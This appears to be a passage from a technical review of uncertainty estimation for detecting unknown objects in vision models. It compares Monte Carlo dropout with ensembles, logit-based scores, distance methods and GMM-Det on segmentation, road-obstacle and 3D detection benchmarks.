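Djupskås, Riemer-Sørensen and Stasik (2025), in *Unreliable Monte Carlo Dropout Uncertainty Estimation*, tested whether dropout uncertainty rises where training data are missing. They took 15, 50 or 150 noisy points from a curve that combines a sine wave with a parabola, and left out every point between −0.5 and 0.5. Their dropout network had two hidden layers of 32 units and a drop rate of 0.15. For comparison, they fitted a Gaussian process and a Bayesian neural network whose weights they sampled with a slower method that follows the posterior more closely.

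The Gaussian process and the Bayesian network had wider 95% intervals in the gap in the training data and beyond its ends than near the training points. The dropout network's variance stayed nearly constant over the whole range and was sometimes lower where data were missing. Four runs with different random seeds produced different curves with the same flat variance.

The result was similar with two input dimensions, where the training points surrounded a circular hole. The Gaussian process was uncertain inside the hole, but the dropout network's variance was no higher there than elsewhere, even though its errors were large. Gal and Ghahramani's full formula for the variance also includes a constant for noise in the data, but adding the same amount everywhere would not have made the variance higher inside the hole than outside it.

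These tests disprove the general claim that dropout sampling becomes less certain away from its training data, but they don't show how often it fails in detectors. In the tests, the training data lacks one range of a single number, whereas an elephant presents a detector with a new combination of thousands of features. Detectors also convert logits to scores, so the same spread in the logits changes the score a lot near 0.5 and very little near 1.

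Djupskås and colleagues also used different activation functions in the dropout and Bayesian networks, so the sampling method may not explain the whole difference. They say that more experiments are needed before anyone can fully reject dropout sampling. In the 2018 comparison of grouping rules, SSD with dropout and the best rule separated unknown objects from correct detections better than a single pass did, so its uncertainty evidently varied across inputs.

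The Gaussian process succeeds on single numbers because distance along a line is a good guide to how unfamiliar a number is. That success does not extend to photographs, because the distance between two images' pixels is only weakly related to whether they show the same kind of animal.

### Human movements in a gym

Khanal and Zhou (2026), in *Severe Domain Shift in Skeleton-Based Action Recognition*, tested dropout sampling on a network that recognises actions from the positions of a person's joints. They trained it on three-dimensional studio recordings of 120 actions and then ran it on 29,005 exercise sequences from gym videos. The videos gave only two-dimensional positions, so Khanal and Zhou set the missing depth to zero. Accuracy fell from 63.2% to 1.6%.

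Entropy from 20 dropout passes separated the gym sequences from the studio recordings with an AUROC of 0.811. The highest softmax score from one ordinary pass reached 0.943, and disagreement among three separately trained networks reached 0.981. Given one gym sequence and one studio recording, dropout sampling ranked the two in the wrong order about 19 times in 100, compared with 6 for softmax and 2 for the ensemble. Khanal and Zhou don't report the entropy of a single ordinary pass, so some of the difference between dropout and softmax may come from using entropy instead of the highest softmax score.

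Accuracy on the gym sequences stayed below 1% with 5, 10, 20 and 30 dropout passes, and removing the most uncertain predictions still left almost all the others wrong. The paper concludes that the limitation is structural and does not come from too few samples.

This part of the evidence is weak because no uncertainty score could have done much better. At an accuracy of 1.6%, only 3.2% of the most certain half of the predictions would be correct even with a perfect ranking. The ensemble had the best AUROC, but 99.4% of its retained predictions were also wrong. Khanal and Zhou did not report how AUROC changed with the number of passes, which would have been more informative.

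A plot of the network's features explains the low dropout score more convincingly. The gym sequences fell inside the clusters formed by the studio actions, just as the elephant was mapped to the cow's region of the plane. The overlap can't have been complete, though, since plain softmax separated most of the gym sequences from the studio actions. The gym sequences also lacked depth data, so the sensor changed as well as the activity, and the result may not carry over to an unknown animal photographed with the usual camera.

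### Entropy and mutual information on retinal images

In theory, mutual information should flag unfamiliar inputs better than predictive entropy, because it leaves out aleatoric uncertainty. This advantage depends on how well the dropout samples represent epistemic uncertainty.

In *Not Just How Much, But Where*, Toure and Stephens (2026) compared the two scores in selective prediction, where a system decides the cases it is most certain about and passes the rest to a doctor. They grouped 39,970 retinal photographs into four grades of diabetic eye disease, two of them serious enough to need treatment. They then measured the share of serious cases kept by the system that it graded as healthy or mild, averaged over all the proportions of cases it might keep, so a lower value is safer.

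| Sampling method | Predictive entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| Dropout before the last layer, 30 passes | 0.249 | 0.425 |
| Bayesian network, 30 passes | 0.604 | 0.436 |

Entropy did much better than mutual information with dropout, but mutual information did better with a Bayesian network, which learns a distribution for its weights. Toure and Stephens suggest that dropout estimates epistemic uncertainty only coarsely, so the aleatoric part that mutual information subtracts still contains useful information.

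Every photograph belonged to a known grade, and ambiguous images probably caused many of the errors. This favours entropy in both networks, so it doesn't explain why the order changed. The results are a reason to test both scores on a detector instead of choosing mutual information on principle, but they don't establish that entropy is better for elephants. When Toure and Stephens showed Japanese characters to Bayesian networks trained on pictures of clothing, mutual information reached an AUROC of 0.724, compared with 0.665 for the highest softmax score.

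Another of their experiments concerns networks in which only the last part is random. They replaced some training labels with wrong ones, which should raise aleatoric uncertainty without changing epistemic uncertainty. For each 1% rise in aleatoric uncertainty, mutual information changed by at most 0.04% in one compact type of Bayesian network trained from start to finish, and by about 0.1% in a Bayesian network with more parameters and in dropout sampling. It changed by between 0.74% and 1.83% when they attached a last part of the compact type to a frozen, pretrained network. Detectors usually start from pretrained networks too, although developers often continue to train the early layers.

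### The dispute over the Bayesian interpretation

Gal and Ghahramani expected the predictions from dropout sampling to form a distribution with many peaks. Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) argue in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?* that the method itself creates these peaks. For example, if the trained weights are 3 and 2 and dropout can set each one to zero separately, every sample is (3, 2), (3, 0), (0, 2) or (0, 0), however many peaks the true posterior has.

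They illustrated this with a ten-weight model whose posterior they could calculate exactly. The masks produced 1,024 combinations of weights, none matching the weights that had generated the data. The dropout approximation therefore gave the true model zero probability, unlike the bell-curve approximations they tried.

This test is harsh, because a deep ensemble of five networks would also fail it. Such an ensemble puts all its probability on five points, yet ensembles usually give better uncertainty estimates than dropout. The positions of the points seem to matter more than their number.

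Le Folgoc and colleagues also describe dropout as a modified Bayesian model in which every weight has an on–off switch and the prior favours weights of zero. Proper inference would use the data to update the probability of each switch, but dropout keeps sampling the switches from the prior. Osband and colleagues' objection about duplicated data stems from this same lack of updating.

Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, had already proposed an answer to this objection. They treat the drop rates as part of the approximate posterior and optimise them during training. Random masks worsen predictions on the training data, and the ELBO sums this loss over all examples, so more data should lower the rates. Osband and colleagues accept that learned rates improve the approximation in the long run, but point out that nothing guarantees how quickly it improves or how close it comes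 to exact Bayesian inference.

Whether dropout sampling counts as Bayesian depends on how much we take the term to imply. It is a form of variational inference with a very restricted set of distributions, and with learned dropout rates it can respond to the amount of training data. But neither property guarantees that its uncertainty will rise on an unfamiliar input. A learned rate is the same for every image, so the cow and the elephant in the trunk example would still get identical scores.

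### Uncertain labels and unfamiliar inputs

Li and colleagues go further and argue that even perfect Bayesian inference would not measure whether an input is unfamiliar. A classifier's uncertainty is about which known label to assign, not whether the input belongs to any known class. For example, a classifier trained on cows and horses but not elephants may be unsure how to label a blurred horse, yet confidently label an elephant as a cow.

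They found both kinds of mismatch in networks trained on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Some of the photographs show objects from several classes, and uncertainty scores barely separated these from images of unknown classes, with an AUROC of about 0.6. Across 14 networks, a threshold that accepted 95% of the known images also accepted more than 60% of the unknown ones on average.

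Valdenegro-Toro takes the opposite view, that detecting unfamiliar inputs requires accurate estimates of epistemic uncertainty. His reason is that these inputs lie outside the model's training set, where it can't make correct predictions.

Li and colleagues imagine a Bayesian model trained on unlimited data about cats and dogs. The model would become certain of its weights, so its epistemic uncertainty would disappear, yet it would confidently label an airplane as a cat or a dog. They tested the idea by fitting a Bayesian last layer to fixed features, with airplane, dog and truck as the known classes. As they added training data, detection of unfamiliar images got worse and approached that of an ordinary network.

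This argument is strongest when the features are fixed. In a whole network, many settings of the weights may fit unlimited pictures of cats and dogs equally well and still disagree about airplanes, just as the weight pairs (5, 0) and (1, 4) both fit any number of examples in the toy model. Some epistemic uncertainty could then remain. Li and colleagues' argument about feature overlap is stronger, because even the most careful inference about cow and horse labels won't make a network represent a trunk.

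The argument matters most when the aim is to report unknown objects, because a system that only has to avoid acting on wrong labels can reasonably reject the blurred animal too. Whether an uncertainty estimate is suitable can therefore depend on its purpose. Oddly, Osband and colleagues criticise dropout because its uncertainty need not shrink with more data, while Li and colleagues criticise better Bayesian methods because theirs does.

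### Ensembles and perturbed weights

Training several networks separately addresses the first problem, that the masks cover only a small region. When Djupskås and colleagues combined dropout networks trained from different seeds, the uncertainty rose in the gap, much as it did for the Gaussian process. Combining networks trained without dropout gave an even closer match, so the improvement evidently came from the separate training rather than the masks.

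Ensembles only partly address the problem of overlapping features. Training doesn't require any of the networks to detect trunks, so they may all ignore this feature. But the networks start from different random weights, and whatever remains of those weights after training may respond to a trunk differently.

Osband and colleagues deliberately strengthen this effect. They add a fixed, random network to each network and train only the original so that the sum of the two fits the data. The sums agree on the training examples but can still differ elsewhere because each includes a different random network. For linear models with Gaussian noise, a version that also adds noise to the training targets samples from the exact posterior. They developed the method for reinforcement learning agents and did not test it on detectors.

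In *Known Meets Unknown*, Zhao, Fang and colleagues (2025) add random noise to all the weights of a single trained network instead of removing some. They run seven or nine noisy copies, average their scores and measure how far the average is from the original score on a log-odds scale. If a score of 0.99 falls to an average of 0.80, its log-odds fall from 4.6 to 1.4, a shift of 3.2.

In contrast to dropout sampling, a small value for the average change in the outputs under noise indicates an unknown input. Zhao and colleagues argue that noise shifts the outputs for known classes in a consistent direction, while the changes for unknown inputs vary randomly and cancel out in the average. They acknowledge that this does not hold for near unknowns, whose features overlap with those of a known class.

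The method therefore adds a second step for these cases. It trains a classifier to separate the inputs flagged by the noise test from the training data, then uses it to flag more of the remaining inputs. A decision tree trained on the enlarged set of flagged inputs makes a final check. On one dataset, accuracy rose from 73.0% with the noise test alone to 95.3% with both steps, and on another from 72.0% to nearly 100%. On the third, the noise test alone reached 99.7%.

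Most of the gain on the two harder datasets thus came from learning what the unknown inputs look like. This requires a batch of unlabelled inputs that includes enough unknowns, and a car that encounters an elephant for the first time won't have one. Zhao and colleagues also chose their settings on validation data that contained samples of the unknown classes, so the results don't show how well the method would work without such examples. All three datasets came from industrial control systems, and none contained images.

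## Repeated passes in segmentation and 3D perception

A semantic segmentation network assigns a class to every pixel instead of drawing boxes around objects. Each pixel shows the same spot in every forward pass, so software can average its class scores and compute entropy, mutual information or variance from them without matching boxes between passes. There is also no confidence threshold that could remove an unknown object before the uncertainty test. But the result is a map of uncertain pixels, which the system still has to group into objects.

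The matching problem returns in some newer networks, such as Mask2Former, which predicts a fixed number of masks, each with its own class scores. The fourth mask in one pass may not cover the same object as the fourth mask in the next, so *U-SEG* (Smith and Ferrie, 2026) pairs each mask with the most similar one from the previous pass before averaging.

### Bayesian SegNet

In *Bayesian SegNet*, Kendall, Badrinarayanan and Cipolla (2015) applied dropout sampling to segmentation in the same year as Gal and Ghahramani's paper. Their network's encoder compresses the image into features, and its decoder expands these back to full resolution. They used a drop rate of 0.5, took the mean class scores as the prediction, and averaged the variance over the classes to get one uncertainty value per pixel.

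Applying dropout throughout the network made the network fit the training data less well. In a small version tested on road scenes, dropout worked best when applied only to the deepest half of the encoder and decoder. Mean IoU, the overlap between predicted and labelled pixels averaged over classes, rose from 46.4% without dropout to 55.8% with dropout and 50 passes. The same network reached 55.7% with dropout off at test time, so nearly all of the gain came from training with dropout. Sampling helped more on two networks that other researchers had already trained with dropout, adding 1.8 and 3.2 points on VOC.

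The uncertainty predicted errors on known classes well. The full network correctly labelled 86.7% of all road-scene pixels and 99.7% of the tenth with the lowest uncertainty. Ten passes took 90 milliseconds, compared with 35 for one.

Kendall and colleagues found high uncertainty mainly along the borders between classes, on distant or partly hidden objects, and on objects that look alike, such as cyclists and pedestrians. They did not test unknown classes. A system that uses an uncertainty map to find an unknown object, such as an elephant, has to distinguish it from these other areas of high uncertainty.

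### From uncertain pixels to objects

Borders between known objects are a particular problem because they can still be mistaken for unknown objects when mutual information is used. If the outline of a cow against grass shifts slightly between passes, a pixel on the outline may get cow and grass scores of (0.98, 0.02) in half the passes and (0.02, 0.98) in the other half. Its predictive entropy is then 0.693 nats and its mutual information 0.595 nats. Both are high, much as expected for an unknown object.

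If uncertainty is high for one pixel on either side of an object's outline, the uncertain band for an object of 100 by 100 pixels contains 800 pixels, equal to 8% of the object's area. For an object of 10 by 10 pixels, the band contains 80 pixels, equal to 80% of its area. Road obstacles are often that small. If obstacles cover 0.3% of a two-megapixel street image, they occupy about 6,000 pixels in total. A few nearby cars could have 3,000 pixels of outline between them, and the two-pixel band along it would cover as much area as all the obstacles.

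Chan, Lis and colleagues (2021), in *SegmentMeIfYouCan*, provide a default procedure for turning pixel scores into regions:

1. Flag every pixel whose score exceeds a threshold.
2. Join flagged pixels that touch, including diagonally, into regions.
3. Discard regions smaller than 500 pixels in full street scenes, or 50 pixels when only the road counts.

The size limit removes specks, but it may also remove a distant obstacle while keeping a two-pixel band along 300 pixels of outline, which has 600 pixels. The default threshold is also chosen to give the best pixel-level F1 on the test images, so it could not be set this way in a deployed system.

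### Dropout sampling on road-obstacle tests

Blum, Sarlin and colleagues (2019), in *The Fishyscapes Benchmark*, tested several uncertainty scores on a segmentation network trained on Cityscapes. One test set, Static, has VOC objects such as cows, sheep and dogs pasted into street scenes. The other, Lost & Found, has photographs of real obstacles, most of them small. For dropout sampling, they added dropout to the encoder and used mutual information as the score.

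Average precision (AP) here measures how well uncertainty ranks pixels on unknown objects above other pixels. Random scores would get an AP of 0.3 on Lost & Found and 2.5 on Static. The false-positive rate is the percentage of ordinary pixels flagged by a threshold that catches 95% of unknown-object pixels.

| Method | Lost & Found: AP | False-positive rate | Static: AP | False-positive rate | Mean IoU, known classes |
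|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax score | 1.8 | 44.8 | 12.9 | 39.8 | 80.3 |
| Softmax entropy | 2.9 | 44.8 | 15.4 | 39.8 | 80.3 |
| Dropout sampling | 9.8 | 38.5 | 48.7 | 15.5 | 73.8 |
| Extra class for leftover pixels | 10.3 | 22.1 | 45.0 | 19.4 | 70.4 |
| Dirichlet network | 34.3 | 47.4 | 31.3 | 84.6 | 70.5 |
| Feature density, several layers | 4.3 | 47.2 | 62.1 | 17.4 | 80.3 |

The extra-class method and the Dirichlet network, which predicts a distribution over class probabilities, both used Cityscapes pixels outside the labelled classes in training. Feature density measures how common a pixel's features are in the training data.

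Dropout sampling had more than three times the AP of softmax entropy on both sets, a clearer advantage than in Faster R-CNN. But retraining with dropout lowered mean IoU on known classes by 6.5 points, and detecting 95% of the real obstacle pixels required flagging more than a third of the other pixels.

Results on SegmentMeIfYouCan were less favourable. Its anomaly track has 100 web photographs of street scenes with animals, unusual vehicles and other objects outside the Cityscapes classes. Its obstacle track has 327 images with objects such as stuffed toys and tree stumps lying on the road, and scores only the road area. The table compares results from 2021 with more recent ones that Mu, Chen and Xu (2026) collected in *LARAD* alongside those of their own method.

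| Method | Anomaly track: AP | False-positive rate | Obstacle track: AP | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax score | 28.0 | 72.0 | 15.7 | 16.6 |
| Dropout sampling | 28.9 | 69.5 | 3.7 | 50.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 17.7 | 91.1 | 1.1 | 77.2 |
| Maximised entropy, best in 2021 | 85.5 | 15.0 | 85.1 | 0.8 |
| UNO (2024) | 96.3 | 2.0 | 93.2 | 0.2 |
| MultiShiftSeg | 91.9 | 4.9 | 95.3 | 0.07 |
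| LARAD (2026) | 96.6 | 2.5 | 90.6 | 0.07 |

On the anomaly track, dropout sampling barely beat the maximum softmax score, and on the obstacle track it was far worse. The deep ensemble came last on both, although ensembles usually outperform dropout. Chan and colleagues attribute the poor obstacle results of some other methods to road surfaces that differ from those in Cityscapes. The same difference may have affected dropout sampling, because a snowy or dirty road could make the passes disagree, and nearly all the scored pixels are road.

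Dropout sampling showed further weaknesses when pixels were grouped into regions. At the most lenient overlap requirement, it found 87 of the anomaly track's 262 labelled regions and produced 1,320 false ones, while the highest softmax score found 58 and produced 681 false ones. On the obstacle track, dropout sampling found 37 of 388 regions and produced 2,782 false ones.

Obstacles make up 0.12% of all pixels in the obstacle track and ordinary road makes up 39%, so the false-positive rate strongly affects what share of flagged pixels are on obstacles. At a threshold that catches 95% of obstacle pixels, only 0.6% of the pixels that dropout sampling flags would be on obstacles. With a false-positive rate of 0.07%, the share would be 81%.

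### What leads these tests in 2025 and 2026

None of the recent leading methods that Mu and colleagues list uses dropout sampling. Their own method, LARAD, first computes 1 minus the highest class score for each pixel from a single pass. A small added branch then processes only the suspicious patches and predicts the obstacle masks. They trained this branch on synthetic anomalies, including more than 6,000 images in which they moved ordinary background objects onto the road. The appearance of a familiar object, such as a traffic cone, may not be enough on its own to show that it is in the wrong place.

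Using the highest softmax score to detect anomalies gave an AP of only 28.0 on the anomaly track in 2021, so most of LARAD's improvement must come from its stronger network and its training examples. The 2021 leader also trained on objects outside the known classes. The comparison with dropout sampling is therefore unequal, because dropout sampling needs no examples of unknown objects.

No method leads on every benchmark. On Fishyscapes Lost & Found, LARAD reached an AP of 77.8, well below PixOOD's 93.6. Mu and colleagues attribute the gap to LARAD's weakness on very small, isolated obstacles. *OoDDINO* (2025) reports 93.1 for a method that combines pixel scores with an object detector. These figures can't be compared directly with the 9.8 for dropout sampling in 2019. Using the highest softmax score to flag unknown objects gave an AP of 1.8 in the 2019 results and 40.3 in the *OoDDINO* comparison,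 so the network, its training or the choice of test images can change a method's AP substantially.

BRAVO, a challenge that began in 2024, tests how well networks detect unknown objects and how reliably they label known classes in difficult conditions. *First Place Solution to the ECCV 2024 BRAVO Challenge* (2024) gives the official score as the harmonic mean of the two results, which penalizes a weak result more than an ordinary average does. A network with 90 for known classes and 30 for unknown objects would get 45, while the ordinary average would be 60. Vu, Valle and colleagues (2024), in *The BRAVO Semantic Segmentation Challenge Results in UNCV2024*, report nearly 100 submissions and stress the importance of large-scale pretraining and simple network designs.

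Later results on BRAVO support this. *Your ViT is Secretly an Image Segmentation Model* (2025) introduced EoMT, the network that LARAD builds on. EoMT's class scores alone reached an AP of 89.7 on BRAVO's unknown objects, compared with 68.7 and 56.8 for two networks with Mask2Former. In 2025, the challenge added a track for networks trained on synthetic images, according to UNCV's *BRAVO Challenge* (2025).

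Pretraining also makes it less clear which objects count as unknown. EoMT starts from DINOv2, which was trained on a very large collection of unlabelled images that may well have included the kinds of object in these tests. If so, these objects are unknown in that they had no label in training, but not under the stricter definition that Miller and colleagues used.

Dropout sampling might still help these stronger networks. Smith and Ferrie tested it, along with slightly altered copies of the image and predictions from earlier video frames, on Mask2Former with three backbones, including DINOv2. They found that a single pass was adequate for some tasks, while repeated predictions could bring large gains or losses depending on the dataset and backbone. Their unknown-object test compares the total or highest local uncertainty of an image with and without an added object, so a method can pass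 without showing where the object is.

### Repeated passes in 3D detection

A 3D detector estimates an object's position, size and heading from camera images or from lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses and returns a cloud of points. Its output is again a list of boxes, so software has to group them across passes. *Query2Uncertainty* cites a 2018 study by Feng, Rosenbaum and Dietmayer, on detecting vehicles in lidar scans, among the work on dropout sampling for driving.

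In *Query2Uncertainty*, Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues tested how well this works with a camera-based and a lidar-based detector, both trained on nuScenes, a collection of driving scenes with ten object classes. They ran six passes with a drop rate of 0.3 for dropout sampling and trained six networks for the deep ensemble. They then grouped boxes of the same class by position, removed any box that had no match, and averaged the boxes in each remaining group.

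The class gap in the table is the average difference between confidence and precision. The position gap is the average difference between how often a predicted interval should contain the object's true position and how often it does. The position gap is 50% if the intervals never contain the true position. Lower gaps are better.

| Method | Camera: mAP | Class gap (%) | Position gap (%) | Lidar: mAP | Class gap (%) | Position gap (%) |
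|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pass, uncorrected | 38.3 | 8.6 | 4.4 | 54.5 | 15.5 | 4.7 |
| Dropout sampling | 36.9 | 9.5 | 35.9 | 51.8 | 16.5 | 31.6 |
| Deep ensemble | 33.2 | 9.1 | 28.9 | 50.8 | 16.0 | 23.1 |
| One pass, corrected with feature density | 38.4 | 3.0 | 1.5 | 54.4 | 1.8 | 1.5 |

Both sampling methods were less accurate than a single pass, and their confidence was slightly less reliable. The gaps in the last row are much smaller partly because Beemelmanns and colleagues used 40% of the validation data to correct the single-pass outputs and didn't apply the same correction to the sampling methods. Dropout sampling's class gap on the camera detector was only 0.9 points larger than that of the uncorrected single pass.

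The position gap was far larger even without correction. One reason may be that the single-pass network learned to predict the size of its position errors, including those caused by noisy measurements, whereas the spread between passes reflects only how much the sampled networks disagree. Grouping nearby boxes also limits that spread.

#### Crowded scenes and extra passes

Beemelmanns and colleagues attribute most of the problems to how the software grouped boxes. Traffic cones and barriers often stand close together in nuScenes, and the software merged boxes that belonged to different objects. Earlier work had used a simpler dataset whose three classes were cars, pedestrians and cyclists.

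The grouping rules tested were 3D IoU and a coordinate distance, each with several thresholds. For dropout sampling on the camera detector, mAP ranged from 29.9 to 36.7 depending on the grouping rule. Even the best settings did not beat a single pass.

Doubling the number of passes to 12 did not improve the results either. For the ensemble, going from 6 to 12 networks with the same grouping rule reduced mAP from 27.5 to 23.5 and raised the class gap from 10.4% to 11.2%, although the position gap fell from 27.5% to 24.2%. More boxes can improve the estimate of spread, but they also create more chances for wrong merges.

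#### Feature density under changed conditions

The alternative in *Query2Uncertainty* needs only one pass. The detector builds a list of 256 numbers for each possible object. After training, Beemelmanns and colleagues fit a density model to the lists from correctly detected training objects. A low density means that the current object has unusual features compared with those training objects.

In one version, this density changes the temperature, a number that divides each logit before the detector turns it into a score. A higher temperature brings the score closer to 0.5. The density can raise or lower the temperature by at most 20%. If the temperature is 1.5 before this adjustment, a logit of 3 could give a score ranging from 0.92 for very familiar features to 0.84 for unfamiliar ones.

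Beemelmanns and colleagues tested the corrections on data altered to imitate snow, fog, darkness and sensor faults. With the best type of correction for the camera detector, adding density reduced the class gap only from 7.4% to 7.2%. Adding density helped more when they trained and tuned the detector on scenes from Boston and tested it on scenes from Singapore, reducing the gap from 5.1% to 3.6%.

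These experiments measure calibration when conditions change but the object classes stay the same. The study tests dropout sampling and ensembles only on ordinary nuScenes data, so it doesn't show how well they work in snow, in a new city or on unknown classes.

*ReinSeg* (2026) uses STU, a lidar test for unknown objects, in which 87,499 of about 194 million scored points lie on unknown objects, or roughly one in 2,200. With so few, most flagged points would be false alarms even at a false-positive rate of 1%.

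## Single-pass scores and distances compared with sampling

Dropout sampling needs repeated passes through the network, but a single pass gives other signs that an object is unfamiliar, such as the size of the logits and the distance between the object's features and those of the training examples. Scores based on these signs add little or no running time, so repeated passes are worthwhile only if they separate unknown objects from known ones clearly better.

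### Scores computed from the logits

The maximum softmax probability is the highest class score after the softmax. If z(c) is the logit for class c, it is

maximum softmax probability = max over c of exp(z(c)) / Σₖ exp(z(k))

The maximum logit is simply the largest z(c). Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed the energy score, which uses all the logits:

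E = −T ln Σ exp(z(c) / T), summed over classes

T is a temperature, usually 1. Familiar inputs should have low energy, so researchers often use −E, which, like the other two scores, is high for familiar inputs. The system rejects a detection if its score is below a threshold.

The table applies these scores to a detector with the classes cow, horse and background.

| Region | Logits | Maximum softmax | Entropy (nats) | Maximum logit | Negative energy |
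|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow in plain view | (9, 6, 5) | 0.936 | 0.274 | 9 | 9.07 |
| Elephant | (5, 2, 1) | 0.936 | 0.274 | 5 | 5.07 |
| Speck, either cow or horse | (5, 5, 1) | 0.495 | 0.739 | 5 | 5.70 |

Every logit is exactly 4 higher for the cow than for the elephant, but the softmax removes this difference, so no threshold on softmax scores or their entropy can separate the two. A maximum-logit threshold of 7 accepts the cow and rejects the elephant. Softmax scores and entropy show that the speck is ambiguous, but its maximum logit is the same as the elephant's. By energy, the speck even appears more familiar than the elephant, because it has two high logits instead of one.

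With T = 1, the scores are related by

ln(maximum softmax probability) = maximum logit + E

For the elephant, this is 5 − 5.07 = −0.07, the logarithm of 0.936. Known objects tend to have a higher maximum logit and a lower E, so the two partly cancel in the softmax score. Liu and colleagues give a real example with a network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. A CIFAR-10 test photograph got a softmax score of 1.0 and a picture of a house number got 0.99, but their negative energies were 11.19 and 7.11.

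The network was then tested on six sets of unfamiliar images. At thresholds that accepted 95% of the known images, softmax accepted 51.0% of the unfamiliar ones on average and energy accepted 33.0%. Energy improved average AUROC much less, from 0.909 with softmax to 0.919, and lowered it on two of the six sets.

Liu and colleagues justify the energy score by relating energy to how probable an input is under the training distribution. The connection is loose because the ordinary training loss depends on the logits only through the softmax, and therefore doesn't fix an image's energy.

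Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Open-Set Recognition*, explain more concretely why logits are informative. The last layer computes each logit by multiplying the image's feature vector by the weights for a class, so a longer feature vector tends to give a larger maximum logit. During training, the vectors for known classes grew much longer than those for unknown classes. Longer vectors reduce the loss on images that the network classifies correctly, while shorter ones limit the loss on difficult images. Unknown objects often produce short vectors too, although an elephant that strongly activates the features for cow would be an exception.

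### Distances from the training examples

Bendale and Boult (2015), in *Towards Open Set Deep Networks*, introduced OpenMax, which checks whether the whole pattern of logits is typical of the predicted class:

1. For each class, average the logit vectors of the training images that the network classifies correctly.
2. Measure how far each of these vectors is from the average, and fit a Weibull distribution to the largest distances.
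3. For a new image, use these distributions to estimate the probability that it is an outlier for each of its top few classes.
4. Lower the logits of those classes accordingly, move the amount removed to an extra "unknown" class, and apply the softmax.

The Weibull distribution comes from extreme-value theory, which describes the largest or smallest values in a sample. OpenMax fits it to only the largest distances because its purpose is to detect when a new distance is beyond the normal range for the class.

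Suppose the average logit vector for cow is (9, 6, 5). The elephant's vector of (5, 2, 1) is 6.9 units away. If the fitted distribution gives that distance an outlier probability of 0.8 and OpenMax adjusts only the cow logit, that logit falls from 5 to 1 and the unknown class gets the other 4. The softmax of (1, 2, 1, 4) gives the unknown class a probability of 0.81.

OpenMax is weaker at detecting unknown objects that resemble known classes. Bendale and Boult note that an unfamiliar kind of shark can produce much the same pattern of scores as a known shark, only with lower values, so they also reject images whose highest score is low.

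Mahalanobis distance usually works on the features of an earlier layer. If φ is the feature vector of the new object, μ(c) the average for class c, and C a covariance matrix shared by all classes, the score is

d = min over c of (φ − μ(c))ᵀ C⁻¹ (φ − μ(c))

The covariance matrix adjusts d for how much each feature normally varies. If the variance within each class is 4 for bulk and 0.25 for neck shape, an animal 2 units from the cow average in bulk has a d of 4/4 = 1, while one 2 units away in neck shape has a d of 4/0.25 = 16.

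A nearest-neighbour score is the distance to the k-th closest training example. If the closest examples are at distances of 0.02, 0.03, 0.05 and 0.09 and k is 3, the score is 0.05. This method makes no assumption about the shape of a class, but the system has to store and search the training features. Distance scores can't flag an elephant as unknown if the network gives it the same features as a cow, which is a known class.

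### How GMM-Det works

Miller and colleagues adapted the distance approach to object detectors in 2021. Their method, GMM-Det, changes the detector's training and then models the logits of each known class.

The change to training is an anchor loss, which pulls an object's logits toward a fixed point for its class. Each point has the value α in the position of its own class and −α in the others. With the known classes cow, horse and dog and an α of 5, the point for cow is (5, −5, −5). The classification loss becomes

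usual classification loss + λ × ‖z − a(y)‖

where z is the logit vector, a(y) the fixed point for the true class y, and λ a small weight. Logits of (9, −5, −5) identify a cow almost perfectly, so the usual loss is close to zero, but the anchor loss is 4. The anchor loss therefore also discourages logits that are larger than necessary. Miller and colleagues set λ to 0.1 for VOC and 0.05 for COCO.

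After training, they run the detector on the training images and collect the logits of correctly detected objects. A detection must have an IoU of at least 0.6 with the labelled box and a score of at least 0.7 for the true class. They then fit a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of bell curves, to the logits of each class:

p(z | c) = Σⱼ π(c, j) N(z; μ(c, j), C(c, j))

Each bell curve j has its own weight π, mean μ and covariance C.

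A mixture can represent a class that forms several clusters. Suppose cows seen from the front have a cow logit near 4 and cows seen from the side have one near 8, each with a standard deviation of 0.5. A single bell curve fitted to both peaks at 6, where there are almost no cows. Its log-likelihood is −1.6 at 6 and −2.1 at 4, so a logit in the nearly empty gap counts as more typical than one at the center of a cluster. A mixture of two curves gives −8.2 at 6 and −0.9 at 4.

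Miller and colleagues choose the number of curves that best separates correct detections from misclassified known objects on validation images, without using unknown objects.

At test time, GMM-Det computes the log-likelihood of each detection under every class mixture and rejects the detection if all the values are below a threshold. In the example with α = 5, logits of (5, 2, 1) for an elephant give a softmax score of 0.936 for cow. But these logits are 9.2 units from the fixed point for cow and even further from the other two, so the likelihood would probably be low under all three mixtures.

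Sometimes the class with the highest likelihood differs from the class with the highest score. Between 75% and 97% of detections with this mismatch were errors, but GMM-Det doesn't use the mismatch to identify errors.

### GMM-Det against ensembles and BayesOD

The table compares GMM-Det with unmodified detectors, ensembles of five, and BayesOD, which fuses overlapping boxes from 10 dropout passes. The test images included held-out classes. "Kept" is the percentage of correct detections that remain when the threshold accepts 5% of open-set errors. "Score" and "entropy" indicate whether the method ranks detections by their highest class score or by entropy.

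| Detector and method | VOC: AUROC | Kept | COCO: AUROC | Kept | Time per frame (ms) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, entropy | 0.874 | 48.7 | 0.903 | 59.6 | 35.6 |
| Faster R-CNN, ensemble, entropy | 0.879 | 55.0 | 0.906 | 60.0 | 208.3 |
| Faster R-CNN, GMM-Det | 0.931 | 70.2 | 0.924 | 69.5 | 38.9 |
| RetinaNet, score | 0.818 | 31.8 | 0.839 | 51.2 | 44.1 |
| RetinaNet, ensemble, score | 0.830 | 34.8 | 0.844 | 51.2 | 217.4 |
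| RetinaNet, BayesOD, score | 0.844 | 41.8 | 0.854 | 55.0 | 357.1 |
| RetinaNet, BayesOD, entropy | 0.782 | 27.5 | 0.871 | 58.0 | 357.1 |
| RetinaNet, GMM-Det | 0.873 | 53.1 | 0.910 | 68.2 | 50.8 |

GMM-Det performed best with both detectors on both datasets, and it added less than 7 milliseconds per frame. With Faster R-CNN on VOC, it kept 70.2% of correct detections at the strict threshold, compared with 55.0% for the ensemble. The ensemble processed fewer than five frames per second, and BayesOD fewer than three. With at most 100 open-set errors allowed on COCO, GMM-Det would keep 1,720 more correct detections than the ordinary Faster R-CNN and 3,797 more than the ordinary RetinaNet.

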